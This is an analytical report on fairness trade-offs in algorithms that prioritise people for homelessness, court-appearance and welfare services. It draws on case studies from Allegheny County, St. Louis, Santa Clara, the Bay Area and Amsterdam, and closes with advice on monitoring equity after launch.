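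Place becomes a poor substitute for group membership when groups are more mixed across districts. If only three in five households lived in their group's main district, equal reach between districts would close just 3 points of the 25-point gap. Adjusting the cut-offs until A and B were equal would then lose 17 correct selections.

Serving whole neighbourhoods is cruder still, because it ignores individual scores. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who pays the RENT?*, modelled door-to-door outreach to tenants at risk of eviction. One policy visited every property in the neighbourhoods with the most high-risk properties, while others used individual scores to choose which properties to visit. Travel between neighbourhoods cost more in the model than travel within them, which favours staying in one area. Even so, when they fitted the model to eviction records from St. Louis, one of the most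 segregated American cities, individual targeting reached considerably more high-risk households on the same budget.

That result concerns efficiency and does not show how either policy would affect racial balance. It also may not apply to every service. The same paper cites research on a school dropout warning system, which found that individual scores improved outcomes no more than broader targeting did.

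Most applicants for homelessness services are poor, so an income rule may do little to distinguish between them. If the model already uses income or benefit records, giving extra priority for poverty counts the same fact twice and moves places to people at lower risk. But if the model lacks good income data, adding it could improve the model's accuracy.

Better measures of need are the most attractive substitute because they can narrow a gap without losing correct selections. In the example, the gap falls from 25 percentage points to about 5, but the county must pay for 240 interviews. Changing the label can have a similar effect. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced predicted health costs with a label that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients fell by 84%. Neither method guarantees equality or helps if the current scores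 already capture need well.

#### Whether substitutes face the same objection

American courts look at why an agency adopted a neutral rule. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if officials chose it because of its harm to a group, but not if they merely knew about the harm. In the table, the rule of equal reach between districts has a purpose apart from race, since a county may want to serve all its districts fairly. The other district rule, which makes A and B equal, is the best substitute for a racial cut-off but also the easiest to attack as one, because officials would have to calculate racial results and move the cut-offs until they matched.

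Lower courts have accepted some neutral rules that officials adopted partly to increase diversity. A selective public high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top pupils from every middle school. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024. The Justice Department took a stricter view in its July 2025 guidance, warning recipients of federal money that choosing areas for their racial composition can be an unlawful proxy for race. The guidance does not bind courts, but a county that depends on federal grants may not want to risk going against it.

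A possible example is in Multnomah County's August questionnaire, which asks adults without children whether they or their ancestors ever lived in North or Northeast Portland, an area that includes the city's historic Black neighbourhoods. The form does not give point values, so the answer may have no effect on priority. If the answer earned points, the county would need a reason such as past displacement from the area, and HUD might still call it a proxy.

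Treating people differently because of where they live can raise the same objection in Europe. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with ethnic origin, even though it also affected residents who were not Roma.

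A direct measure of need is the easiest substitute to defend, because it serves a purpose regardless of its effect on racial balance. For example, under its agreement with HUD, Multnomah County may not ask whether English is someone's second language, but it may ask whether they face a language barrier. Someone who cannot read a lease in English could still receive points for language, but a fluent English speaker who grew up with another language no longer would.

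## Decide how strict to be, and who decides

In the invented county, each percentage point by which the gap in reach is narrowed means 0.4 fewer correct selections. Officials can estimate that trade-off from past data, but the data can't settle whether to accept it. Two officials could agree on every figure and still want different lists, one because the original list finds 10 more households in need, the other because they believe households in need should have the same chance of help in B as in A. Neither would be making a statistical mistake. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) notes that scholars often describe fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people can understand the idea well and still disagree about what it requires.

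A county that keeps the original list is also making a decision. It acts as if a one-percentage-point gain in equality were worth less than 0.4 correct selections, even if nobody has said so.

### Ways to set the limit

The simplest method is a fixed ratio. Analysts often borrow 0.8 from American employment guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Regulators use the ratio to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely, and it does not account for need. In the invented county, a ratio of 0.8 between selection rates would give A 104 places and B 56. The list would include 77 households in need instead of 80, but reach would still differ, at 33% in A and 16% in B.

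If the county applies the ratio to reach instead, it loses 8 of its 80 correct selections. In the second invented county, where the records describe newcomers badly, the same rule would cut correct selections from 55 to 11. An agency that adopts a ratio of 0.8 without first estimating this loss could therefore lose a tenth of its correct selections or four-fifths.

A menu of options like the one the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office received shows officials what they would give up under each option before they choose. Whoever writes the menu still has a lot of influence. If the county's menu offered only the original list and equal reach, officials might never learn of the list that reaches 25% of A and 20% of B and finds 72 households.

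An agency can also infer how much people value parity between groups by asking them to choose between pairs of options. Suppose an official prefers equal reach with 70 correct selections to a 25-point gap in reach with 80. She then values closing each point of the gap at 0.4 correct selections or more. If she would still choose equal reach with 65 correct selections but not with 60, that value is between 0.6 and 0.8. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, suggest questions of this kind for people who are unwilling to say outright how much they would give up for parity.

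Modellers sometimes make the choice without announcing it. Allegheny County's new weights for its housing score lowered women's share of the top scores, although the new weights were not meant to address equity between the sexes.

### The case against fixed constraints

In a 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued for treating people of similar risk alike. In the 2023 journal version, they and three co-authors made a broader argument about consequences. They argued that common fairness constraints typically lead to a strongly Pareto dominated policy, meaning one that everyone in a large class of stakeholders would reject in favour of another available policy.

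Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove a result of this kind for college admissions. They suppose that a stakeholder values admitting an applicant at

chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group

where λ is zero or positive and differs from one stakeholder to the next. They show that if the college follows any of several causal definitions of fairness, it will almost always end up with both fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions are possible but make up a negligible share of all populations.

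One of these definitions requires admission rates to be equal across groups, both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. In the invented county, this would mean equal reach, plus equal selection rates among households that would have kept their homes anyway.

| Requirement | Places for A | Places for B | Correct selections in A | Correct selections in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
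| None | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Equal reach | 70 | 90 | 35 | 35 |
| Equal reach and equal false positive rates | 91 | 69 | 29 | 29 |

The 91 riskiest households in A include about 45 in need, too many to satisfy both conditions, so the county would have to pass over some of these households for others at lower risk. Both groups would do better under equal reach alone. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that another prominent definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. The equivalent in the county would be a lottery among all 10,000 households, which would find about five in need.

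Only equal reach avoids this objection, because no other list of 160 households includes more households in need from both groups. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues plotted the best available trade-offs for an imaginary ride programme, the policy with equal false negative rates was also on the curve, so it would suit somebody's preferences. The remaining objection is that the rule fixes one trade-off between equality and correct selections, and nobody is asked whether they accept it.

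The theorem also assumes that stakeholders care only about the results in the formula. The proof doesn't cover someone who thinks that people in equal need have a right to an equal chance and who won't trade that right for more correct selections. The theorem further assumes that the college can tailor its policy to get the results it wants. That may require a separate cutoff for each group. American law almost certainly forbids a public agency to set cutoffs by race, so an agency may be unable to adopt the policy that everyone would prefer.

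The older argument for a single cut-off works best when errors do the same harm to everyone and the agency can act on every case above the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that when resources are short, as they always are for scarce social services, policymakers might decide to put the well-being of certain groups first.

There is also the practical reply that outsiders can check whether an agency has met a constraint, while a modeller could lower a weight without anyone noticing. The optimal rules of Wilms and Heitz allow for partial equality, so a constraint can also be mild.

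### Free rides to court in Santa Clara County

Missing a court date in the United States can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, to study an imaginary programme of free rides to court. The programme ranks clients by

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) ÷ cost of the ride

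The researchers assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears in court and that rides cost $5 a mile each way. If a client lives two miles from court and has a 60% chance of appearing without a ride, spending $20 raises that chance by 40 percentage points, or 2 points per dollar. For a client with the same chance who lives six miles away, the same gain costs $60, or 0.67 points per dollar, so that client ranks much lower.

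This ranking favours White clients over Vietnamese clients, who tend to live farther from the courthouse. Based on data on 65,193 court dates, the programme would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client on a budget of $50,000 a year. In an earlier draft, also titled *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021), the averages were $7.40 and $5.38, based on 22,283 cases and a budget of about $80,000. Requiring equal spending would close the gap, but it would shift money to longer rides, so fewer people would get to court.

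#### What the public preferred

To find out how people would balance these aims, the researchers surveyed 297 Americans whose sex, age and ethnicity roughly matched those of US adults. Respondents read about a place with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, where Black clients live farther from court on average. They chose among five ways to divide the rides, including one that got the most people to court and another that spent the same on each group. About half the graphics listed the options in reverse order, because people may favour whatever they see first.

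The vast majority of respondents would give up some court appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on average, but people within each party disagreed widely. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that fixed rules may not reflect what stakeholders want. The wide disagreement supports that conclusion, but the averages support it less, because the average answer in both parties was close to equal spending, which is one of the fixed rules the researchers criticise.

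The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. In the draft's survey of 136 people, the options described the share of rides that Black clients would get, and respondents preferred about half on average. The later survey described money instead, and respondents again preferred about half on average. These policies differ when rides cost more for one group. Suppose a ride costs $20 for a White client and $30 for a Black client, and the budget is $1,200. Splitting the money equally pays for 30 rides for White clients and 20 for Black clients, while splitting the rides equally gives each group 24 and spends $720 on Black clients. People may prefer an even split of whichever quantity the question describes. The two surveys had different respondents and options, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an agency could test for this by asking the question both ways.

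#### How the programme would learn

Once an agency knows its preferences, it can write them as a single sum to maximise:

average appearances per client − λ × (departure from equal spending)

The departure is the difference between each group's average spending and the overall average, summed over the groups, and λ is its weight. If the agency knows how much each option would help each type of client, it can use linear programming, a standard technique, to find the best policy within the budget in a second or two.

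A new programme doesn't have this information, so the researchers designed a method that learns as it goes. The office assigns treatments to the first few clients at random. For each later client, it re-estimates the effects from all the results so far and follows the best policy under those estimates. One version uses the optimistic end of the plausible range for each effect, so the office keeps trying options it knows little about instead of settling too early on one that looked good at first. Another version, Thompson sampling, draws a guess at random from that range.

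The researchers simulated this process 2,000 times, each time with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients, a budget of $5,000 and a choice between a ride, a transit voucher and nothing. Both versions achieved more during the learning period than assigning help at random throughout, and they had found better policies after any given number of clients. The optimistic version spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the overall average of $5, and adding a penalty for unequal spending reduced that shortfall to $2.21.

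The weight behind that result, λ, shows how easily a value judgement can become a technical setting. The paper's table gives λ as 0.004, so each dollar by which a group's spending departs from the average counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients. The text gives 0.0006, or 0.6 missed appearances per 1,000 clients. One figure is presumably a slip, but the two imply very different views about equality, and the researchers took neither from their survey.

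They also prove an upper limit on the data needed to find a nearly optimal policy. The limit is the same with or without a preference for equal spending, because an office can calculate how a policy divides its money before it knows whether the rides work. This doesn't apply to equal reach, which depends on who would have missed court without help.

No client in the study received a ride. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge the legal limits on using race and point out that a programme with enough money for everyone would have little reason to equalise spending. They add that discouraging judges from issuing warrants for missed court dates might be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail.

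### What community input changed

In St. Louis, local people helped write the rules. *Community- and data-driven homelessness prevention and service delivery* used the same records of 10,043 households as Kube and colleagues. Community partners told the researchers which groups mattered to them and which service they expected to suit each group. They expected people with several health problems to do best in transitional housing, which provides up to two years of shared accommodation with support, and families with children to do best in rapid rehousing, which provides a short-term rental.

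The model's estimates of who would seek help again within two years supported the partners' views on families and on health problems, except that people with mental health problems did relatively worse in transitional housing. The researchers therefore redefined the priority group as people with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability). The estimated share of this group seeking help again was 6.1 percentage points lower with transitional housing than with rapid rehousing. Families without such problems did better with rapid rehousing, by 3.2 points.

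The final rules are short enough for a caseworker to explain:

- Households that are about to lose their homes get prevention money.
- Homeless households in the priority group get transitional housing if a place is free that week.
- Other homeless families with children get rapid rehousing if it is available.
- Everyone else enters a lottery for the remaining places.

| Assignment | Cost | Expected to seek help again |
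|---|---|---|
| Actual services | $5.47 million | 27.8% |
| Community rules | $5.47 million | 26.8% |
| Best assignment of each household, same budget | $5.47 million | 26.2% |
| Best assignment of each household, larger budget | $6.84 million | 25.6% |

The rules achieved about three-fifths of the improvement that was possible on the same budget. The rest was given up to have rules that people can read and dispute. Households headed by women still did worse than those headed by men, but the gap was smaller under the rules than under either actual services or the best assignment on the same budget. None of the methods particularly favoured Black households.

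The results are simulated, and the overall gain is about one percentage point. People with mental health problems who entered transitional housing may also have differed from others in ways that weren't recorded, which is a reason for caution before an agency overrules local experience. The data also come from 2009 to 2014, before federal reforms changed how cities assign homeless services.

A committee on homelessness among Black residents of Los Angeles, convened by the local homeless services authority, reported in 2018 that Black people returned to homelessness more often, despite equal housing rates. This finding changed what researchers measured. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, whose authors include Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, followed up with several definitions of fairness for each stage, from the caseworker's recommendation to the tenant's situation afterwards,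 so that people with no background in statistics could say which inequality concerned them. They would also have to decide whether a policy may use race, and whether a vulnerability score is enough or the policy should consider who would benefit most.

Vayanos and colleagues have separately developed an algorithm for learning how policymakers weigh fairness against efficiency. Such tools can help policymakers state their disagreements more precisely, but may not resolve them. The Los Angeles policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed still disagreed after seeing the results of competing rules.

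### The objection to optimising predictions at all

A panel that debates how strict a constraint should be has already accepted that the agency will rank people by predicted outcomes. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that agencies should not take this for granted. They describe seven problems that recur when organisations use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions on the predictions:

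- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The label may not measure what matters.
- The people a model scores may differ from those in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Adjusting the algorithm may not fix unequal performance between groups.
- People cannot easily contest a score.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better one.

Because these problems are hard to fix by improving the model, Wang and colleagues conclude that the organisation should have to show that its use of predictions is legitimate.

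Queues and questionnaires have many of the same problems as algorithms. For example, people can tailor their answers to an interview more easily than they can change their hospital records. An agency can also reduce some of these problems, for instance by running a trial like Johnson County's.

The objection about contesting decisions is harder to answer. Someone who doesn't get a call from an outreach team may never know that a model scored them, so they have nothing to appeal. Where people do apply, an agency can let caseworkers override the score, or use simple rules like those in St. Louis, and it can measure how much accuracy this loses. An agency may prefer a slightly less accurate system that people can challenge, even if, as Wang and colleagues could argue, every override gives up some of the accuracy that justified the model.

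Optimisation can also narrow the question, because a model can find the best use of 160 places without anyone asking why there are only 160. The St. Louis researchers accept that better targeting does nothing about the shortage of affordable housing that creates the demand. This is a good reason to consider larger budgets and policy changes too, though an agency with 160 places this month still has to choose 160 households.

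### Whose preferences count, and for how long

The respondents to the ride survey were members of the public, while Johnston and colleagues interviewed policymakers. Neither group necessarily speaks for the people waiting for help. Those applicants have a direct interest in the result because they are harmed if the service misses them, and those from A and B may want different rules. Taxpayers pay for the service and elected officials answer for it, so they also have a claim to be heard. None of these studies shows how much weight each group's views should get.

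Even a panel with agreed members needs a way to combine their answers. Suppose five people would give up at most 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4 correct selections for each percentage point of equality. In the invented county, each point requires giving up 0.4. The average answer is 0.5, which favours equal reach, but the median is 0.3, and a majority would vote to keep the original list. Because the method can change the decision, the panel should agree on one before anyone knows which result each method would give.

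It is also unclear how long such preferences last. The two ride surveys sampled different people at different times, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. An agency could ask the same people the same questions a few months apart, with the options reordered. Large changes in their answers would be a reason not to rely on a precise weight.

The trade-off can also change after the county adopts a constraint. Suppose equal reach initially means giving up 0.4 correct selections per point, but this later rises to 1. The constraint will still require equal reach, even though the official who valued a point at 0.6 to 0.8 correct selections would no longer support it. The county could record the most correct selections it is willing to give up per point and reopen the decision if the loss exceeds that limit. A new label, a different list size or a change in the law would also be reasons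 to review it. But frequent reviews give opponents of the constraint more chances to weaken it, and the groups it protects may have little say in when those reviews happen.

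## Test whether equity survives in use

An equity constraint balances the list, but a household must get through several other steps to benefit. It has to apply before the agency can score and prioritise it. Staff must then contact the household, check its paperwork and make an offer, and the help has to work. Suppose that 200 households in each of two groups will lose their homes without help, and that the list has equal reach among those who apply.

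| Stage | Group A | Group B | Share who get through, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will lose their homes without help | 200 | 200 | |
| Apply and get a score | 160 | 120 | 80% and 60% |
| Make the priority list | 40 | 30 | 25% and 25% |
| Get an offer | 32 | 20 | 80% and 67% |
| Receive the help | 24 | 12 | 75% and 60% |
| Keep their homes because of it | 16 | 6 | 67% and 50% |

The programme saves the homes of 8% of A's households in need and 3% of B's. A's rate is no more than a third higher than B's at any step, but the differences multiply. Staff would normally offer unclaimed places to the next names on the list, and the group that is easier to contact would get more of those too.

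Dividing each count by the one above it shows where a group falls behind. The first row is the hardest to fill in because people who never apply leave no record.

### The Allegheny Housing Assessment before its launch

In *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020), the designers of Allegheny County's housing score list several complaints about the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire that the score replaced in August 2020. The interview could take 45 minutes, and much of the information it collected was already in the county's records. Someone could reveal intimate details, score high enough to join the waiting list and still never get housing. No one had checked whether high scorers in the county were at greater risk.

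The designers used past assessments to measure how often a person who went on to suffer an outcome had a higher score than a person who did not. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Outcome within a year | VI-SPDAT | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 59% | 83% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 71% |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 57% | 79% |

The comparison favours the new model because it was trained to predict these same three outcomes. But people with its top score were also 3.6 times as likely as everyone else to die within a year, which the designers had not trained it to predict. Another weakness of the interview was that many people with a jail record said they had never been in jail. Early evidence suggested that this under-reporting was not random, so it may have lowered some groups' scores more than others'.

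Before the launch, the county had the consultancy Eticas audit the model. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, compared groups in past records. According to the designers' summary, the auditors rated the risk of racial discrimination as low and the risk for women as medium, because the model seemed to under-protect women slightly. They also reported that staff try to contact each client three times before moving to the next name, and work through the top of the list in whatever order they can manage. Past records cannot show how these steps will affect each group.

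The designers also simulated who would get the beds expected to come free in a year, applying the same priority rules to each score. Of 415 beds for single people, Black clients would get 203 under the new model and 127 under the VI-SPDAT. Of 192 family places, Black families would get 85 under the new model and 99 under the VI-SPDAT.

### What changed after the launch

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about a third of them after the launch. It counts a client as served if a housing provider enrolled them, though enrollment does not guarantee a home. The "records only" row below is calculated from the study's other figures.

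| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Served before the launch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served after the launch | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| After the launch, assessed from records only | about 20% | about 21% |
| After the launch, also given a questionnaire | 15.4% | 30.0% |
| Share also given a questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |

Service rates rose for both Black and White people. The gap between the two rates widened from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, although the Black rate rose from 82% to 84% of the White rate.

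Based on the simulation, the county had expected a larger gain for Black clients. The simulation forecast that they would get 49% of single beds under the new model, close to their actual 47% share of the Black and White clients served after the launch. But it estimated their share under the VI-SPDAT at 31%, when the actual share before the launch was about 46%. These figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different years and types of housing. Even so, the simulation probably overstated how badly Black single adults had fared under the old system, and therefore how much they stood to gain.

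The model removed a bias in the scores. Before the launch, Black clients averaged 7.5 on the VI-SPDAT and White clients averaged 8.4. People with the same score were equally likely to get a service. After the launch, Black clients averaged 7.1 out of 10 on the new scale and White clients averaged 6.6, and service decisions began to follow the new scores.

#### The staff override

Most of the remaining gap arose among people whom staff also assessed with a short questionnaire, the Alt-AHA. Staff must use it for people whose records are too recent, who are new to the county or have not lived there consistently, or who are fleeing domestic violence. They sometimes use it in other cases and must record why. The county then takes the higher of the two scores, so this override can only raise someone's priority.

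Suppose that one person in five scores 9 or 10 on each scale, and that the two scores are unrelated, as they were among clients who had both. Someone with one score has a 20% chance of scoring 9 or 10, and someone with two has a 36% chance of doing so on at least one scale.

White clients were twice as likely to get a second score, largely because the county had fewer records on them. It is reasonable to ask these clients more questions, since the model may score a person with few records too low. The rule for combining the scores is harder to justify. The county could use the questionnaire alone when records are poor, or ask everyone near the cut-off the same questions.

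The designers had expected staff to need the questionnaire in fewer than 10% of cases, but staff used it for 18% of the single adults in the study. If the county's more recent figure of about 5% holds for single adults, the effect would be much smaller.

The questionnaire may not be the whole explanation. Only 399 people took it, and White clients in general were more often disabled or chronically homeless, which affects what housing they can get. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among the 399 was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. The study's estimate suggests that the model helped high-risk Black clients, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. The pandemic also changed housing policy during the same period. One of the researchers had led the model's development, though the results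 do not favor it.

The study left out families, the group in which the designers had forecast that Black clients would lose places. It also predates the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2025 update of the model, so the county needs a new comparison that includes families.

### Bay Area prevention programmes

Six homelessness prevention programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area share an online application. Applicants who pass a check on income, address and recent hardship answer 14 to 20 questions, and their answers earn points. Each programme sets its own cut-off score to suit its budget, and anyone who has been homeless in the past two years gets priority automatically.

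Klingmann and Gross followed 54,769 applications from May 2021 to July 2025. The programmes prioritised 33,266 of them (61%) and had paid 18,075 of those (54%) by March 2026. They also paid 5,941 applicants who had not reached the cut-off, mostly in San Francisco before 2023 and probably as part of the pandemic response. A quarter of recipients were therefore paid outside the screener's rules, and an audit of the screener alone would have missed them.

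#### Who applied

Black people head 21% of the area's vulnerable renter households, meaning low-income renters who spend over half their income on rent. They made up 39% of applicants and 43% of prioritised applicants, so most of the increase in their share happened before the screener scored anyone. In San Francisco, which supplied 78% of the applications, Asian people head 31% of vulnerable renter households but made up 17% of applicants. Across the programmes, people aged 62 and over head 30% of vulnerable renter households but made up 15% of applicants.

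These differences don't show that outreach was unfair. Census data on rent and income leave out past homelessness and family wealth, so Black renters may be at higher risk than others with the same rent burden and have more reason to apply. Language, stigma or fear of immigration authorities may also keep some Asian and Hispanic households from applying. Application data alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart, and only the second would call for a correction, in the form of more outreach.

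The San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing (2025) found that Black families had lower access to homelessness prevention, which seems to contradict the applicant figures. Both could be true, because a group can be over-represented compared with its share of poor renters but under-represented compared with its share of people who become homeless.

#### What the screener did

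The programmes prioritised 67% of Black applicants, 49% of Asian applicants and 75% of applicants aged 18 to 24. Some of these differences are by design, since households with children earn extra points, and recent homelessness, which triggers automatic priority, is more common among Black and young applicants. The automatic rule had a limited effect, because 84% of the recently homeless applicants had enough points without it.

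These figures are selection rates and don't measure whom the programmes reached. Judging whether 67% was too high or too low would require knowing who would have lost their homes without help. A second phase of the evaluation will estimate whether the programmes reduced homelessness, including for particular groups.

San Francisco raised its cut-off from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, and the share of applicants it prioritised fell from 73% to 60%. The pooled figures mix applicants from before and after such changes, so a programme should also compare groups separately under each cut-off.

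#### Who got paid

The programmes paid 60% of prioritised Hispanic applicants, 47% of White applicants and 44% of young adults. If 75% of young applicants were prioritised and 44% of those were paid, then 33% of all young applicants were paid. This equals the overall rate, so their advantage at screening had disappeared. Klingmann and Gross also list young adults among the groups most likely to be paid, at 37% to 38%, so one of their figures must be wrong.

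In Oakland, 37% of prioritised applicants who had recently been homeless received payment, compared with 55% of the others. The recently homeless applicants may have been harder to contact, or some may already have lost their homes. Faster contact might help them more than extra points, since they already have automatic priority.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct bias in a punitive system. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications for likely errors, and investigators could then demand bank records or visit applicants at home. The city wanted fewer investigations and the same share of people wrongly flagged in every group.

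The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed each version of the city's model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, a ratio of 1.3. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data so that errors by non-Western applicants counted for less and errors by Western applicants counted for more. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared.

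The city used the corrected model to score nearly 1,600 live applications from June to August 2023, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In the first tests, it had wrongly flagged men 14% more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

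Chance could explain some of the reversal. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, which could easily happen by chance. If it wrongly flagged one in five, the gap would be 176 women to 144 men, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the cut-off. Over half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for real applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction addressed only nationality, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

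The two accounts disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced them, which left the city with nothing to compare the model's results with. An agency can preserve a comparison by having staff assess a random sample of cases without seeing the model's score.

### A monitoring routine

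Tests before launch can miss all of these problems. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, makes the general point that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. An agency should therefore decide before launch what to record. For every eligible person in every round, including those it does not select, it should log:

- group membership, with "unknown" as a category of its own
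- the score, the model version and the cut-off in force
- how the person got priority (by score, automatic rule or staff decision) and the reason for any override
- each attempt at contact, and the date and result of the eligibility check, offer and payment or move-in
- whether the person suffered the outcome in the following year

#### When to review and reset

Counts of overrides, contacts and payments are available immediately, so an agency can compare them by group every three months. If the label covers 12 months, resetting the cut-offs once a year is usually enough, with an extra review if the list size, label or eligibility rules change. Assessment scores also need periodic checks. EveryOne Home (2025) reports that Alameda County, California, hired consultants in 2024 to check about 8,500 recent assessments for continuing or new disparities in scores.

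Once a service is running, its successes distort the outcome data, because households that keep their homes through its help are not recorded as having been in need. In the invented county, the equal reach list includes 35 of the 160 households in need in each group. Suppose all the listed households get help, and it works for two-thirds of those in A and half of those in B. Only about 12 of the 35 in A then lose their homes, compared with 17 or 18 in B. An analyst who measures need by recorded losses would find a reach of 9% in A and 12% in B, and might move places to A, the group that the programme already helps more.

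To avoid this, the agency needs to know what happens to similar people without help. A small lottery near the cut-off would provide that comparison, though only for people with scores in that range. The agency could also use people it prioritised but never contacted as a comparison, although they probably differ from the rest in ways that affect their risk.

#### How much uncertainty to expect

The table shows how far chance can move measured reach when true reach is 25% in every group. The last column compares two groups of the same size.

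| People in need in the group | Range of measured reach in 19 rounds out of 20 | Gap between two groups that chance would produce in 1 round out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% to 42% | 24 points or more |
| 100 | 17% to 33% | 12 points or more |
| 400 | 21% to 29% | 6 points or more |

When a group has only 25 people in need, an annual check can detect only a very large gap. The agency can pool several years of data for that group, or rely more on the earlier stages, where it can count everyone on the list and not just those who would have suffered the outcome.

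Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an agency makes five independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 23% chance of at least one. If it acts only when the same comparison fails in two separate rounds, its chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 1%.

#### When to suspend the model

Some faults, such as a broken data feed or a change in what the label records, justify suspending the model at once. But a gap in reach may be noise, so a reasonable rule is to suspend the model if the gap exceeds a limit set in advance, is larger than chance would normally produce, and appears in two consecutive rounds. The agency should also suspend the model if it finds no more people in need than a simple rule would, such as ranking people by how recently they were homeless.

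Overrides can have a tighter limit because the agency can count them exactly. In Allegheny County, a 10% limit based on the designers' forecast would have prompted a review when staff gave the questionnaire to 18% of single adults. The review might have found good reasons for every case, so exceeding the limit should not automatically suspend the model.

An assistive service still has to choose people while its model is suspended. The agency needs a fallback, such as a lottery among eligible applicants or its previous questionnaire, and should measure in advance how that method treats each group. Amsterdam had measured this for its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on the caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had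 postponed it several times by June 2025.
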